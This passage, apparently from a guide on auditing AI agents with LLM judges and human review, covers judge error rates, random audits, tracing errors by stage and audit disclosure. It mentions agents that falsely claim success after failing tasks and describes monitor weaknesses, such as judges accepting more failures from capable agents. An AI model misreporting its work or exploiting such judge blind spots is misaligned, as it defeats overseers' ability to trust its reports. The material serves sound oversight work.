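error = [θ(*s* − *s*₀) + (1 − θ)(*t*₀ − *t*)] / (*s*₀ + *t*₀ − 1)

When violations are rare, 1 − θ is close to 1, so a small change in specificity causes an error that is large relative to the true rate.

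Judges' error rates can differ far more than in this example. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench that measured how many successful runs each judge recognised as successful.

| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Longest third of runs |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

The longest third includes runs that reached a length limit. Ameur and colleagues stress that the figures don't prove that length caused the drop, since longer runs may also involve harder tasks. Either way, error rates the shop measures on short sessions about a single order may not hold for an agent that handles long disputes.

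A new version of the same agent can cause similar problems. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with software test results for successive versions of coding agents. Correcting the verdicts with error rates from the older version increased the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The exact increase is uncertain because the correction failed in about a quarter of the resampled datasets used to calculate the confidence interval. On the same tasks, judges also accepted more failed solutions from more capable agents. Upgrading an agent could therefore make an audit less reliable even if the audit itself stays the same.

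The auditor should measure the error rates again after any substantial change to the agent's model, instructions or tools. Dubois and colleagues recommend the same when the model that reads the logs changes. The auditor should also repeat the measurement when the policy is reworded, since Weng and colleagues found that rewording alone can change a judge's verdicts.

### Correcting the estimate with a random human audit

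Ameur and colleagues propose having people judge a random sample of each agent's own runs, where every run has a known chance of being selected. In a simple version, people read all 585 flagged sessions and a random tenth of the 9,415 others. Suppose they confirm 90 violations among the flagged sessions and one in the random tenth. That one violation represents about ten, so the estimated total is 100.

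Their full method also uses a prediction for every run, for instance from the judge's verdict and the length of the log:

estimate = average over all runs of [prediction + (*R* / φ) × (human verdict − prediction)]

Here *R* is 1 if a person judged the run and 0 otherwise, and φ is the run's chance of being selected for human judgment. A violation counts as 1 and a compliant run as 0. Every run contributes its prediction, and each judged run adds a correction that also accounts for similar runs nobody judged. Wrong predictions make the estimate less precise, but the corrections cancel the prediction errors on average. This holds only if the selection is random and the human verdicts are right.

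In a simulation with four agents, the standard correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. The random audits kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points. Error rates can instead be measured separately for each kind of run, but this needs many labels. With 48 kinds and 600 labels, only 21% of the new runs belonged to kinds with enough labelled examples. Ameur and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real agents with live judges.

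Random audits estimate recall imprecisely when violations are rare. Finding one violation in a sample of about 940 unflagged sessions is consistent with anywhere from 1 to about 55 missed violations, or recall between 62% and 99%. The shop therefore still needs planted violations to measure recall.

The auditor also must not stop reading as soon as the result looks good. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which someone recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for a wider interval designed for repeated checks.

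### Finding the stage that caused an error

When the chain gives a wrong verdict, the auditor replaces each stage's output with a human's result, one stage at a time, and reruns the remaining stages. Earlier replacements stay in place.

| Order | What the auditor supplies | Source of the error if the verdict is now correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing records from the payments and approval systems | Log |
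| 2 | Events that a person has grouped | Grouping |
| 3 | Labels that people have agreed on | Labels |
| 4 | A corrected rule | Rule |
| 5 | A verdict worked out by hand from that rule | Monitor |

Suppose the audit reports that a session violated B, although the agent wrote "Allow a week and a half" before the refund. Neither adding records from the other systems nor grouping the events by hand changes the verdict. When a person labels the sentence as a notice, the verdict becomes "satisfied", so the labeller's original label was wrong. If the verdict had stayed wrong, the auditor would have checked whether the rule looked for a notice in the wrong place.

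A session can contain more than one error. After finding the replacement that corrects the verdict, the auditor should restore the earlier automatic results one at a time. If restoring a result makes the verdict wrong again, the stage that produced it needs correcting too. Some sessions with correct verdicts also need this check, because errors can cancel out.

The auditor can also test a single stage on its own. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) did this for labels that show whether an agent falsely claimed success after failing a task. On 200 failed runs, a person's labels matched those from a set of text patterns in 91.5% of cases and those from GPT-5 in 83.5%. The sample left out runs that the patterns had classed as ambiguous, so agreement would probably be lower across all runs. Kahani and colleagues instead deleted correct labels to see how many verdicts changed.

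Counting the errors by stage shows which stage would benefit most from more work. If 40 of 50 false alarms come from approvals missing from the log, a better language model won't remove those 40. The auditor needs new test sessions after each round of corrections, because a rule or prompt adjusted to fit the old sessions will do well on them.

### What the audit report must disclose

A reader of the report needs enough information to judge the numbers without repeating the audit. The figures below are constructed.

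| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 10,250 sessions took place in September. 100 have no usable log. Rule A applied to 1,900 |
| Verdicts | 9,415 satisfied, 585 violated, 150 undecided |
| Unlabelled records | 2,300 messages, mostly in a language that the labeller doesn't support |
| Recall | 45 of 50 planted violations found; 95% interval 78% to 97% |
| False alarms | 20 of 400 clean sessions flagged; 95% interval 3% to 8% |
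| Basis of the error rates | Sessions of the current agent, judged by two people who did not see the audit's verdicts |
| Versions | Agent, log format, event patterns, labelling model and prompt, rules |
| Changes after results | The auditor accepted "a week and a half" as a notice after reading the first flags, which reduced them from 640 to 585 |

Undecided sessions and missing logs can matter more than the measured error rates. If 100 of the 10,000 sessions with a definite verdict contain a violation, as estimated, the rate across all 10,250 sessions is between 1.0% and 3.4%, depending on how many of the 250 undecided or unlogged sessions also contain one. Counting those 250 as compliant would hide this uncertainty, and leaving them out would favour an agent whose logs often fail.

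Auditors must also state whether their rates are raw or corrected. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a compliance score as the share of tasks in which an LLM judge finds no violation. For the shop's 10,000 sessions, this score would be 94.15%, although the agent complied in 99%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks authors to report which correction they used, how large the labelled set behind it was, and whether they used the same set for several agents. They should also state which sources of uncertainty their intervals cover, such as the choice of test cases or variation between repeated judge runs.

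A change made after seeing results can be a legitimate correction, but it can also make the audit look better than it is. Li's study of coding agents discloses such changes well, listing each departure from the original plan with its date and the results already known at the time. The shop could do the same for every change to a rule, word list or prompt, and give the number of flags before and after.
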